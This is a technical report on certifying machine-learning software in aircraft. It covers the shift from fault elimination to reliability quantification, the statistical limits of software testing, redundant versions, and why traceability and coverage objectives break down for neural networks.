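# Assuring machine-learning software in aircraft: from fault elimination to reliability quantification

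## How aircraft systems and their software are approved

In aviation, assurance is the planned work that justifies confidence in a system before an authority lets it fly. For the physical parts of an aircraft, much of this work is statistical. Engineers know roughly how often a pump or a circuit board breaks, and they design so that dangerous combinations of failures are extremely rare. For software, developers instead use fault elimination, a strict programme of planning, review and testing to find and remove faults (defects in a design or program). They do not assign a failure rate to the result. This method suits machine-learning software badly, because the software's behaviour comes mostly from training data and only partly from instructions a programmer wrote. Regulators and engineers have therefore begun to add reliability quantification, which means stating a probability of failure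 and supporting it with statistical evidence.

### Authorities, standards and means of compliance

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approve aircraft designs in their territories. Their central rule on systems for large aeroplanes has the same number in both places. The American version, section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, is law, while the European version, CS 25.1309, is a certification specification that EASA uses to set the requirements for a particular new design. Both are short, limiting how likely a dangerous failure may be and leaving the method of proof to guidance.

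The FAA issues its guidance as advisory circulars, and EASA issues "acceptable means of compliance". A means of compliance is a method that an authority accepts for showing that a design meets a rule. For section 25.1309, the current FAA document is *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The EASA counterpart appears in *CS-25 Amendment 24*, with the changes marked.

Much of the engineering detail comes from technical standards that engineers agree through RTCA in the United States, the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment (EUROCAE) and SAE International (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers). These bodies often publish equivalent documents under two numbers. RTCA's software standard, DO-178C, is also EUROCAE's ED-12C, and the machine-learning document of SAE and EUROCAE is both ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems*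 (2023) is the top-level document and covers the aircraft and its systems as a whole. For more specialised work, SAE refers readers to companion documents: ARP4761A for safety assessment, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware.

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) point out in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* that none of these standards has legal force. A standard gets its standing when an authority recognises it. The FAA recognises DO-178C in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). A manufacturer need not take that route, but one that does must follow it in all applicable respects. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) also allows alternatives, provided that they give an equivalent level of software safety and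 that EASA approves them for the product in question. Arguing equivalence from scratch is hard, so a voluntary standard is probably close to compulsory in practice.

Regulators can also be slow to recognize a revised standard. SAE issued revision B of ARP4754 in December 2023, but the FAA accepts the standard as a development process through a circular, *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), that refers to revision A and is still on the agency's active list.

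### From hazards to numbers

The safety assessment starts with the aircraft's functions, before anyone has decided which parts will perform them. In a functional hazard assessment, engineers consider what would happen if each function stopped working or worked incorrectly. The assessment is qualitative and relies on experience. It can be short even for a complicated device. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear (a sudden change in wind). Its software may be complex, but its possible failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction.

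Each answer describes a failure condition, a state of the aircraft, caused by one or more failures, that affects the aircraft or the people aboard. Engineers grade it by severity, allowing for the phase of flight, the weather and what the crew could do about it. The grade then fixes a quantitative safety objective, the highest acceptable average probability of that failure condition, usually per flight hour. It also fixes an assurance level, the grade of rigour that developers must apply. For large aeroplanes the scheme looks like this:

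| Severity | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ (for reference) | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work; possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or a crew too burdened to be relied on; serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
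| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ | A |

FAA and EASA guidance gives the same limits for major, hazardous and catastrophic conditions. The FAA gives the figure for minor conditions only as a reference and doesn't require a calculation to support it. Levels A to D follow the SAE chart that Durand and colleagues reproduce, and Level E is for software whose failure has no effect on safety. The pairing of levels with conditions is a starting point, because EASA lets manufacturers take credit for an architecture in which independently developed items back each other up, and this can change the level that an individual item needs.

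A probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour means one occurrence in a billion hours. A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would take more than three centuries to accumulate that many. The figure comes from a fairly rough calculation. According to EASA, historical records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. That gave a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system-caused accidents together. Checking an aircraft against this total would have meant analysing all its systems at once. The rule-makers therefore assumed, "arbitrarily" in EASA's word, that an aircraft has about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions, and they allotted each a hundredth of the total, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA traces the same division to the British authority's work on Concorde.

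The figures are guidelines for judgement. No single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophic failure condition, and the FAA does not accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the condition can occur. However, it may accept a result up to three times the hazardous or catastrophic figure, since data on component failures are seldom precise. If a failure condition can arise only in one phase of flight, such as landing, the limit applies to each flight, so designers cannot lower the calculated risk by averaging it over hours of cruising.

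Analysts commonly draw a fault tree to check whether a design meets its objectives. They put the failure condition at the top and work down through its causes, joining them with AND where all must happen together and with OR where any one is enough. They multiply the probabilities of independent events joined by AND. They add the probabilities of events joined by OR, which is accurate enough when the probabilities are small. Early in a project, as part of the preliminary system safety assessment, they also work down the tree to split the objective into budgets for the individual parts. Once the design is final, they carry out a system safety assessment to check that it meets the requirements.

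### Where software leaves the calculation

A pair of failures from a worked example in the FAA guidance shows the arithmetic. The flight lasts 2.5 hours. One failure has a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour and takes effect at once. The other has a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and stays hidden until a check every ten hours. The FAA identifies them only by code. Suppose that they are a flight-control computer and a monitor that should block the computer's wrong commands, and that each device runs a program:

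```
A wrong command moves a control surface (catastrophic)
AND
 |-- The computer sends a wrong command
 |     OR
 |      |-- its hardware breaks:   2 × 10⁻⁵ × 2.5 h = 5 × 10⁻⁵
 |      |-- its program is faulty: no figure; assurance level A
 |
 |-- The monitor does not block the command
       OR
        |-- its hardware is broken: 1 × 10⁻⁶ × 10 h = 1 × 10⁻⁵
        |-- its program is faulty:  no figure; assurance level A
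```

The hardware figures multiply to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight. Dividing by the 2.5-hour flight time gives 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, a fifth of the catastrophic limit. The design in the FAA's example still does not comply, because a further rule applies to catastrophic conditions that need only two failures, one of them hidden. Once the hidden failure has happened, the other failure must have a rate of no more than about 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the computer's failure rate is twice that.

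The hardware failure rates in this sum come, where possible, from service history with the same or similar components. They apply to the middle of a component's life, after early defects have appeared and before wear sets in. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that the software assurance standards deliberately avoid failure probabilities, so in conventional systems only hardware items carry a share of the quantitative safety objective. The calculated 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ therefore covers only electronics failures, on the assumption that other work has dealt with the software.

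Multiplying the failure probabilities also requires the failures to be independent. If the computer and the monitor ran the same program, one fault could make the computer send a wrong command and stop the monitor from catching it. If an applicant cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA treats the set as a single failure, and it does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic. Analysts look for shared causes, including mistakes in requirements and design, in a separate step that the guidance calls common mode analysis.

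The other work is development assurance, which the FAA defines as all the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. (Official texts say "error" or "development error" for what this report calls a fault; a failure is the wrong behaviour that a fault or a broken part produces.) Direct inspection and exhaustive testing can show this for a simple device. An integrated or complex system has too many states to test exhaustively, so developers must do other assurance work, and the assurance level sets how much.

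For software, DO-178C sets objectives for each level, with 71 at level A, fewer at each level below, and none at level E. The developer has to show evidence that each objective is met, for example that the code complies with the design or that the tests cover the requirements. Some objectives also require a check by someone other than the author. Traceability recurs throughout the list. Durand and colleagues describe it as a chain from each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, then to the tests of that code and their results. An inspector can follow the chain in both directions to check that the program meets every requirement and contains nothing extra.

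The level and the probability in the last two columns of the table share a row because both follow from the same severity. The standards contain no claim that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours.

### What a trained model is

A programmer writing conventional software turns requirements into instructions. In machine learning, the engineer chooses the general form of a mathematical function, and a training program sets its numbers, called parameters, from examples. To build a function that reports whether a camera image shows a runway, for instance, engineers collect many images and label each with the right answer. The training program runs the images through the function, measures how far its outputs are from the labels, adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference, and repeats this many times. The result is a trained model. Fitting a straight line to points on a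 graph is the same procedure with two parameters; a deep neural network, the kind of model commonly used for images, often has millions. Learning from labelled examples is called supervised learning, and it is offline when training ends before the system enters service. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, restrict their analysis to offline supervised learning as a reasonable first step towards certification.

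Engineers divide their labelled data into three separate sets. They use the training set to fit the model's parameters and the validation set to compare versions of the model and choose its remaining settings, such as the size of the network. (Elsewhere in aviation, validating requirements means checking that they are complete and correct.) After many such comparisons, the winning version may owe part of its score to luck with those particular images, so a fair measurement needs a test set that played no part in any choice. Durand and colleagues want a quality or certification team to hold the test set where the developers never see it.

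Once training stops and the engineers freeze the parameters, the model is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. Pai points out that if a frozen model misses the runway in one image, it will miss the runway in that image every time, just as an ordinary program with a fault repeats its mistake. Chance affects the choice of training examples and often the training procedure, so Delseny and colleagues' description of machine-learning algorithms as "fundamentally stochastic" fits those steps but not the frozen model.

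A deterministic model can still be wrong on a new image, even if it was right on every training image. In flight the camera hardly ever delivers an exact copy of a training image, so the model must generalise, meaning that it must give the required output for inputs it has never processed. Delseny and colleagues distinguish three reasons why it may not. The chosen form of function may be unable to match the true relation between image and answer, the training examples are only a sample of what the camera will record, and the training procedure may settle on good parameters when better ones exist. None of these need involve a coding error, and the program that runs the model may carry out every multiplication correctly and still produce a wrong answer.

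The usual measure of this weakness is the generalisation error, the expected error of a trained model on new inputs from the conditions in which it will be used. Nobody can compute it exactly, because that would require knowing the right answer for every possible input. Engineers can estimate it from a test set, or show that it is probably below some limit.

An expected error means little without a statement of the conditions it covers. The operational design domain specifies the conditions in which the software is meant to work. For a camera system on an autonomous aircraft, Durand and colleagues recommend that it list conditions such as location, weather, time of day and type of runway, and the proportions in which the aircraft will meet them. The proportions matter because the error is an average over those conditions. A model that is excellent by day and poor at dusk has a higher generalisation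 error for an operator who often flies at dusk than for one who rarely does.

A model usually runs with other software that processes its input and output. In Pai's example, a system warns taxiing pilots of "no entry" signs. Software prepares the camera images, a neural network checks each one for a sign, and further software confirms a sign only when the network has found it in enough of twelve images. Engineers assess one or more trained models and their input and output processing as one unit, called an ML component, or an "ML constituent" in official texts. Pai expects authorities to require an assurance level for such a component, as for any software, and a quantitative safety objective, which until now only hardware has had to meet.

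## Why conventional aircraft software is given no failure probability

In DO-178C, RTCA warns safety assessors that they cannot use assurance levels as they use hardware failure rates. RTCA also gives no guidance on software reliability models, which predict failures from evidence such as a program's structure or the rate at which testers find defects. Its reason is that "currently available methods did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, quote both passages with approval. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, quote nearly the same sentence from the 1985 edition. DO-178C does list reliability models under "Alternative Methods" in its contents, according to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014). An applicant could presumably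 propose one, but would have to make the case for it from scratch.

The system-safety guidance leads to the same conclusion. When EASA consulted on its guidance for CS 25.1309, Airbus objected to treating an assurance level as if it were a safety objective. EASA replied that, for development errors, an objective such as "Extremely Improbable" (the official term for the 10⁻⁹ limit on catastrophic failures) translates into a level of confidence in the development process, such as level A.

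Littlewood and Strigini, specialists in software reliability, thought this unsatisfactory. As they read it, the authorities require a very low failure probability, acknowledge that nobody can prove software achieves it, and then accept a method that doesn't prove it either. They held that engineers who quantify risk everywhere else have no good reason to exempt software. But they agreed with the committees that such a low probability could not be demonstrated.

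### How much testing a number needs

Butler and Finelli (1993) explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how a program that repeats its mistakes exactly can still have a failure probability. The program is either right or wrong on any given input, but inputs arrive in an unpredictable sequence during flight, so failures occur at unpredictable times.

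Suppose that each trial of a program has the same probability p of ending in failure, and that no trial affects another. The chance that n trials all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen n successes and no failures want to claim that p is no higher than some limit. If p were in fact above the limit, a clean run of that length would be a lucky accident, and they must decide how small a chance of such an accident they will tolerate. Call it α. They need

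(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that −ln(1 − p) is almost exactly p when p is small, gives

n ≥ ln(1/α) / p

The testers can then state the limit at confidence 1 − α. For 99% confidence, α is 0.01 and ln(100) is about 4.6, so the required amount of testing is 4.6/p. For 95% confidence, the numerator is 3.0. The same rule determines the size of test sets for trained models.

When the failure rate is expressed per hour, testing is counted in hours instead of trials. Showing with 99% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour requires about 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or some 525,000 years for a single copy of the program. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for safety electronics, contains a table with the same number of hours. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need about 1,500 years. A single failure ends the failure-free period,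 and repairing the fault produces a different program, for which the count starts again.

Butler and Finelli used a slightly stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. On one test unit, the average wait for a failure would be about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 units it would still be 114 years. They also considered running the tests faster than real time, which works for slow systems. A program that receives one input a month and needs a tenth of a second to process it could get through 1.14 million years of inputs in 16 days. But flight-control programs receive ten or more inputs a second, and in 1993 they usually kept their computers fully busy, so their tests could not run much faster than real time.

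Limited computing power is now a weaker objection to testing for billions of hours. Ten thousand emulated copies running at fifty times real speed would cover 4.6 billion hours in about a year. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), reviewing their own debate twenty years on in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. But someone still has to show that the simulator gives the program the inputs it would get in a real flight, and that the "oracle", which decides whether each answer is right, is itself right. At 10⁻⁹, a very rare mistake in either would be enough to invalidate the result.

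The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and have a constant p, which makes them a Bernoulli process. Daniels and Tudor think most software violates these assumptions. They imagine a program with a counter that returns to zero after 65,535 and then produces a wrong output. It would pass 65,535 trials in a row and be certain to fail the next one. They also argue that running a million copies for an hour each does not show that any copy will run for two hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2022) reply in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* that these are mistakes in testing. A competent tester samples the whole range of conditions, including the program's internal memory, and statisticians have long had models for programs whose past affects their future. Ladkin (2022) likewise answers in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that the counterexamples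 do not meet the model's assumptions. That seems logically right, but the tester still has to work out which conditions matter, which is hard.

Neither side believes that testing can establish 10⁻⁹ before an aircraft enters service. They disagree about whether it can establish less demanding figures, and the statisticians have a good example in the main protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. Its software was allowed to fail no more than once in a thousand demands, because other protections backed it up. By the formula, showing this at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 trials without a failure, and Littlewood and Strigini report that statistical testing eventually demonstrated the figure with high confidence.

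### What debugging and clean running predict

Reliability growth models would also require impractically long tests. These models use the times between successive failures, as engineers repair each fault, to extrapolate the reliability of the repaired program. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from six programs. In one program, the failure probability fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input over the first six repairs, and on the fitted curve each further repair would cut it by a factor of about four. At ten inputs a second, their ten-hour target requires a failure probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which the curve reaches after 23 repairs. But the twenty-third fault would cause failures so rarely that testers would wait about 340,000 years to find it. Across the six programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even assuming that the fitted curves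 hold so far beyond the data.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a command-and-control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 time units of testing, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units of testing, it had risen to only 1,054. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving many that rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no upper limit on how much worse that can make the program.

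The best news that testing can bring is a long run with no failure at all. To find out what such a run is worth, Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a "prior" (a spread of belief over the possible failure rates) and revises it as evidence arrives. For an observer who begins with no useful knowledge, and then sees t₀ hours without failure, the result is

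P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Software that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, and about a 1% chance of running another 100,000. For even odds of a billion more hours without a failure, it must first be observed for a billion hours without one.

An observer who starts with strong beliefs can end with strong beliefs. In one of their examples, a tester is willing to run a program for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours before its first failure. The tester must more or less believe this before the test begins, which raises the question of where such a belief could come from.

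A development team's past success gives only limited confidence in its next program. Suppose a team's method has produced n programs, all as reliable as required. For an observer with no earlier opinion about the method, the probability that the next program will also succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, this is 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance that the next program falls short. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the new program resembles the old ones and that somebody has verified the earlier successes. Mathematical proof that a program matches its specification is also limited, because it concerns a formal description that may leave out something about the aircraft or the world. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even if engineers achieved the required reliability, they would not know it until after a great deal of operational use.

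### Why redundant versions do not rescue the number

Hardware designers reach very small failure probabilities by multiplying larger ones, and the same method could be used for software if separately written versions failed independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority answer. With three versions, the system fails only if at least two are wrong on the same input. If each version fails independently with probability p, the system fails with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is about 3p² when p is small. Butler and Finelli set p at one in a million per execution, with one execution a second, and obtained a system failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Testers could confirm that value of p with 4.6 million failure-free trials of each version, which is practical.

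The estimate depends on the versions failing independently. Butler and Finelli calculated that without independence, the same three versions could produce a system failure rate anywhere from zero to about one per hundred hours.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program checked simulated radar echoes against fifteen geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each received fifteen sets of sample data for debugging, and each finished program had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. Each program got a different set of tests so that the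 testing would not filter out the same mistakes everywhere. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million.

Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight versions failed together. The test statistic was 100.5, and any value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at 99% confidence.

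Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four others compared the cosines of angles when the specification called for comparing the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. All the shared faults the researchers had examined by then involved students from both universities, so a common teacher was not the cause.

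Littlewood and Strigini offer a more general reason. Some inputs are harder than others, and teams that never meet will still tend to fail on the hard ones. Suppose that one input in a thousand is hard, and that each version has an even chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 2,000. Two versions written in isolation will fail together on one input in 4,000, whereas if their failures were independent, they would do so on only one in four million.

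Knight and Leveson acknowledge the experiment's limits. It covered one problem, the programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degree courses. They also did not conclude that redundant versions are useless. Daniels and Tudor cite a later analysis of the same data by Les Hatton, who found that a three-version system with a majority vote was on average five to nine times more reliable than a single version. That is a useful gain, but if the versions had failed independently, the expected gain at these failure rates would have been a factor of several hundred.

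Experiments can refute independence where failures are common, but Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment could confirm it at the extremely low failure rates that matter here. If a system is to fail less than once in a billion hours, any two of its versions must fail together less often than that, and confirming this takes as much testing as confirming the system's reliability directly. In their example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independence predicts a joint failure about once in ten billion hours. If the true figure were once in ten million, a hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the testers would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

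Redundant versions therefore remain a precaution with no agreed numerical value. At a meeting that Daniels or Tudor attended, EASA said that for flight controls it would not accept development assurance and quality assurance as the only protection against a shared error that causes total loss of control. EASA stressed that it requires independence but not separately written software. In 2022, it and the FAA were still trying to reconcile their views. Cost used to be the main obstacle to writing several versions. Language models have removed much of that cost, and people have begun to experiment with many versions of a program again, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). These versions may still share misunderstandings, perhaps more so if one model writes them all.

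### The probability that a program has no faults

All these arguments try to prove a low failure rate. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini suggested that this was the wrong thing to try to prove with evidence about development. Reviews, traceability and proofs are ways to avoid or remove faults, so they support the belief that none remain but give little evidence of how often a faulty program would fail. With the computer scientist John Rushby, they then developed this idea into a theory of why aircraft certification works. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) propose that more assurance work raises the probability that the software is free of faults, counting only faults that could cause failures of the severity in question.

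Write p_nf for that probability ("nf" for non-faulty), and p_F|f for the probability that the software fails on a given flight if it does contain such a fault. A fault-free program never fails, so the probability of failure on a flight is p_F|f × (1 − p_nf). The probability of completing n independent flights without a failure is

p_nf + (1 − p_nf) × (1 − p_F|f)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as the flights add up, but the first does not depend on n. If assessors are justified in being 99% sure that a program is fault-free, the chance that it never fails is at least 99%, however many flights the fleet makes in its lifetime. This claim is very different from a failure rate and far easier to reconcile with the official target. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives about a one-in-ten chance of at least one failure among a thousand aircraft over thirty years. A p_nf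 of 0.9 would limit the chance of failure to about the same level.

Regulators will also want some protection in case the program does have a fault, and this has to come from flying without failures. The difficulty is that nobody knows p_F|f, and a Bayesian calculation needs a prior for it. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids choosing one. The assessor commits only to p_nf, considers every possible way of spreading the remaining belief over failure probabilities, and keeps the one that gives the gloomiest prediction. In the worst case all the remaining belief sits on a single value q. After r flights without failure, the probability of m more is then

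[p_nf + (1 − p_nf)(1 − q)^(r+m)] / [p_nf + (1 − p_nf)(1 − q)^r]

and the assessor picks the q that makes this as small as possible. A large q does little harm, because so faulty a program would probably have failed already. A tiny q does little harm either, because the program will probably survive the next m flights too. The worst value lies in between. Whatever the truth about faulty programs, the real prospects can't be worse than this, as long as p_nf is right and the flights are independent.

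For long runs, the formula gives the guaranteed chances in the table below. The second column applies Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no prior knowledge.

| Flights still to come, as a multiple of the clean flights so far | No prior belief | p_nf = 0.9 | p_nf = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 9% | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| 100 | 1% | 90.5% | 99.1% |

Flight tests before certification might supply 1,000 clean flights, while a successful type may make 100 million or more. (The Airbus A320 family had passed 62 million when Rushby and colleagues wrote.) At that ratio, the guarantee is hardly above p_nf. Their answer, which they call bootstrapping, is that a regulator at first needs confidence only in perhaps the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, rather than in the fleet's whole life. If those months pass without a failure, the larger record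 supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on.

The table also shows that nearly all the assurance comes from p_nf, which is the theory's weak point. Littlewood and Strigini's rule for judging a development method, (n + 1)/(n + 2), suggests how much evidence would justify a value for p_nf. An assessor with no earlier opinion needs eight fault-free programs out of eight to reach 0.9, and 98 out of 98 to reach 0.99. The theory's main attraction is that these numbers are attainable, unlike 4.6 billion hours. But the programs must be comparable, and a program that has never failed may still contain a fault that no flight has yet triggered.

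Rife, Huang and Guyer (2019), in *Applying Sensor Integrity Concepts to Detect Intermittent Bugs in Aviation Software*, go further and propose putting such a figure into the fault tree. They multiply a 10⁻⁴ probability that a hazardous fault survives verification by a 10⁻⁵ probability that a runtime monitor (a separate function that checks the software as it runs) misses the fault's effects, to get 10⁻⁹. They do not specify the unit of time, and they concede that someone must still work out how much verification would justify the 10⁻⁴. By the rule above, justifying it would require about 10,000 comparable programs without a single fault.

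Daniels and Tudor report that in nearly thirty years no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed under DO-178B or DO-178C failed to implement its requirements correctly. They take this as sufficient evidence that the standards work. This impressive record leaves out faults in the requirements themselves. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, as Daniels and Tudor say, the software did what its requirements specified, and the requirements were unsafe. A useful p_nf would also have to cover such faults. Littlewood and Strigini replied in 2022 that the appeal to thirty years of experience is a statistical argument but gives no statistics. Making it properly would require showing that most systems had achieved 10⁻⁹ and that they did so because they followed the standard. They expected that an honest estimate of p_nf would still leave too high a chance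 of catastrophe over the life of an aircraft type, and that failure-free testing and operation would be needed to reduce it.

Rushby and colleagues proposed two ways to test their theory. The first is to find out what values of p_nf people can defend. Researchers could ask certifiers, for example, how many of 100 systems that had met all seven DO-178C objectives for reviewing low-level requirements (the detailed ones from which programmers write code) might ever fail because of a flaw in those requirements. They could also count the systems in service that have never failed in that way, and combine the answers for the different groups of objectives into a figure for the whole standard. The second is to show certifiers the completed model and ask whether it describes what they believe when they approve software. A poor match in either test would weaken the theory. Good data would help most,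 but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting it, or even recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

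## Which fault-elimination methods fail for machine learning and which survive

Fault elimination works because people can compare each product of development with the one before it. They check the broad requirements against the needs of the aircraft, the detailed requirements against the broad ones, the code against the detailed requirements, and the tests against all of them. Machine learning interrupts this sequence in the middle because training, not an engineer, sets the parameters that determine what a runway detector identifies as a runway. Engineers still write down what the detector is for, and the program that runs the finished model is ordinary code.

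The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research consortium at Texas A&M University, listed eight obstacles to certification in *AFE 87* (2020). Its machine-learning project included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the FAA. The software and hardware standards have no guidance for learned algorithms, and developers may be unable to meet some of the standards' objectives or show that a model has no unintended functions. Training data cannot cover every emergency, and both recorded and simulated data must represent the full range of foreseeable conditions. Fog, icing or a scratched lens can degrade the sensors. Slight changes to an input can produce a wrong answer, and even a well-trained model will fail from time to time. AVSI also doubts that a model will behave repeatably, but this concern is weaker for a frozen model, which is deterministic.

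A year later the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee on artificial intelligence published its own review under two titles, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) and EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021). It covers system, software and hardware standards, and EUROCAE describes it as an analysis of why those standards "cannot be reliably used" for this purpose. It was meant as groundwork for a new standard. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, note that the review does not go through the standards objective by objective, and they do so for the lowest level that has any requirements.

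### Requirements, tracing and review

The first problem is writing the requirements. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, uses the term "actionable specification" for a requirement precise enough that engineers can refine it into a program and tell whether any given output is wrong. Developers often turn to machine learning because they can't write one. A classifier of bird pictures may come with gigabytes of examples, but nobody can say exactly what makes something a hummingbird. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, make the same point about runways, whose appearance in all weathers, in all lights and through every sensor can't be captured by any text or conventional model. Engineers therefore collect millions of images and hope these will supply the rest of the requirement. AVSI does not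 accept a training set as a substitute for a specification, because it may be incomplete or unrepresentative and guarantees nothing about inputs outside it.

Engineers can still write requirements for the function as a whole, its measured performance and the data, but they no longer have the low-level requirements from which a programmer would normally write code.

Tracing fails for a related reason. During training, each example changes many parameters, and each parameter affects the answers to many inputs, so no single weight (a parameter that multiplies one of a neuron's inputs) implements a particular requirement. Engineers can list every weight and connection, but AVSI notes that the list does not describe the intended behaviour. The loss matters most when tracing backward from code to requirements, because that is how an inspector would find code that no requirement calls for. AVSI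 compares pruning, in which engineers delete the weights that contribute least, to removing dead code from a conventional program. Pruning can often remove more than 90% of a network with little effect on its performance, but the remaining weights are no easier to trace.

Reviewers have a similar problem, because they can judge whether a line of code is right but not whether a weight is. They could inspect the training images and labels instead, which would at least catch mislabelled examples. However, a change too slight for a person to see can alter a network's answer, so a reviewer who approves an image may not have checked the features that the network uses. Some engineers hope that explainability tools, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced an answer, will make review possible again. Goodloe thinks that these tools help developers find problems but doubts that they add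 much to assurance.

DO-178C classes files that change what a program does without changing its code, such as configuration tables, as parameter data items. A file of weights seems to fit this description, but developers must then verify all the behaviour that results from the file, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider impossible for a large network. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) nevertheless put the weights of two very small networks in this category.

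### Why one test input can cover all the code

Developers write tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, which shows which parts of the code those tests run. Code that no test reaches may be a sign of a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which requires showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

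These measures suit conventional programs because much of such a program's behaviour is in its branches. The instructions for an engine fire run only when the program receives a fire signal, so a set of tests without a fire leaves a visible gap. The code for a simple neural network has almost no branches:

```
for each layer:
    for each neuron in the layer:
        total = bias + sum of (weight × input)
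        if total < 0:  output = 0
        otherwise:     output = total
```

Every image passes through every line of code. The only decision that depends on the image is whether a total is below zero. In a network with hundreds of neurons, a single image will almost always push some totals below zero and others above it, and so satisfy all three coverage measures, whatever it shows. Dmitriev and colleagues quote an experiment by the developers of DeepXplore, a testing tool for networks, in which one randomly chosen input covered 100% of the code. The coverage objective can be met, but meeting it provides almost no evidence, because the behaviour that needs testing is in the weights.

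Researchers have tried measuring test coverage by neurons instead of lines of code, adding test inputs until every neuron has been active at least once. Goodloe calls this easy to achieve and not very meaningful, and Luettig and colleagues cite studies that found neurons to be a poor substitute for lines of code. One reason is that a network's output depends on which neurons are active together. A few images may be enough to activate every neuron in a 300-neuron network at least once, but the network has 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰.

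### What the existing standard still allows

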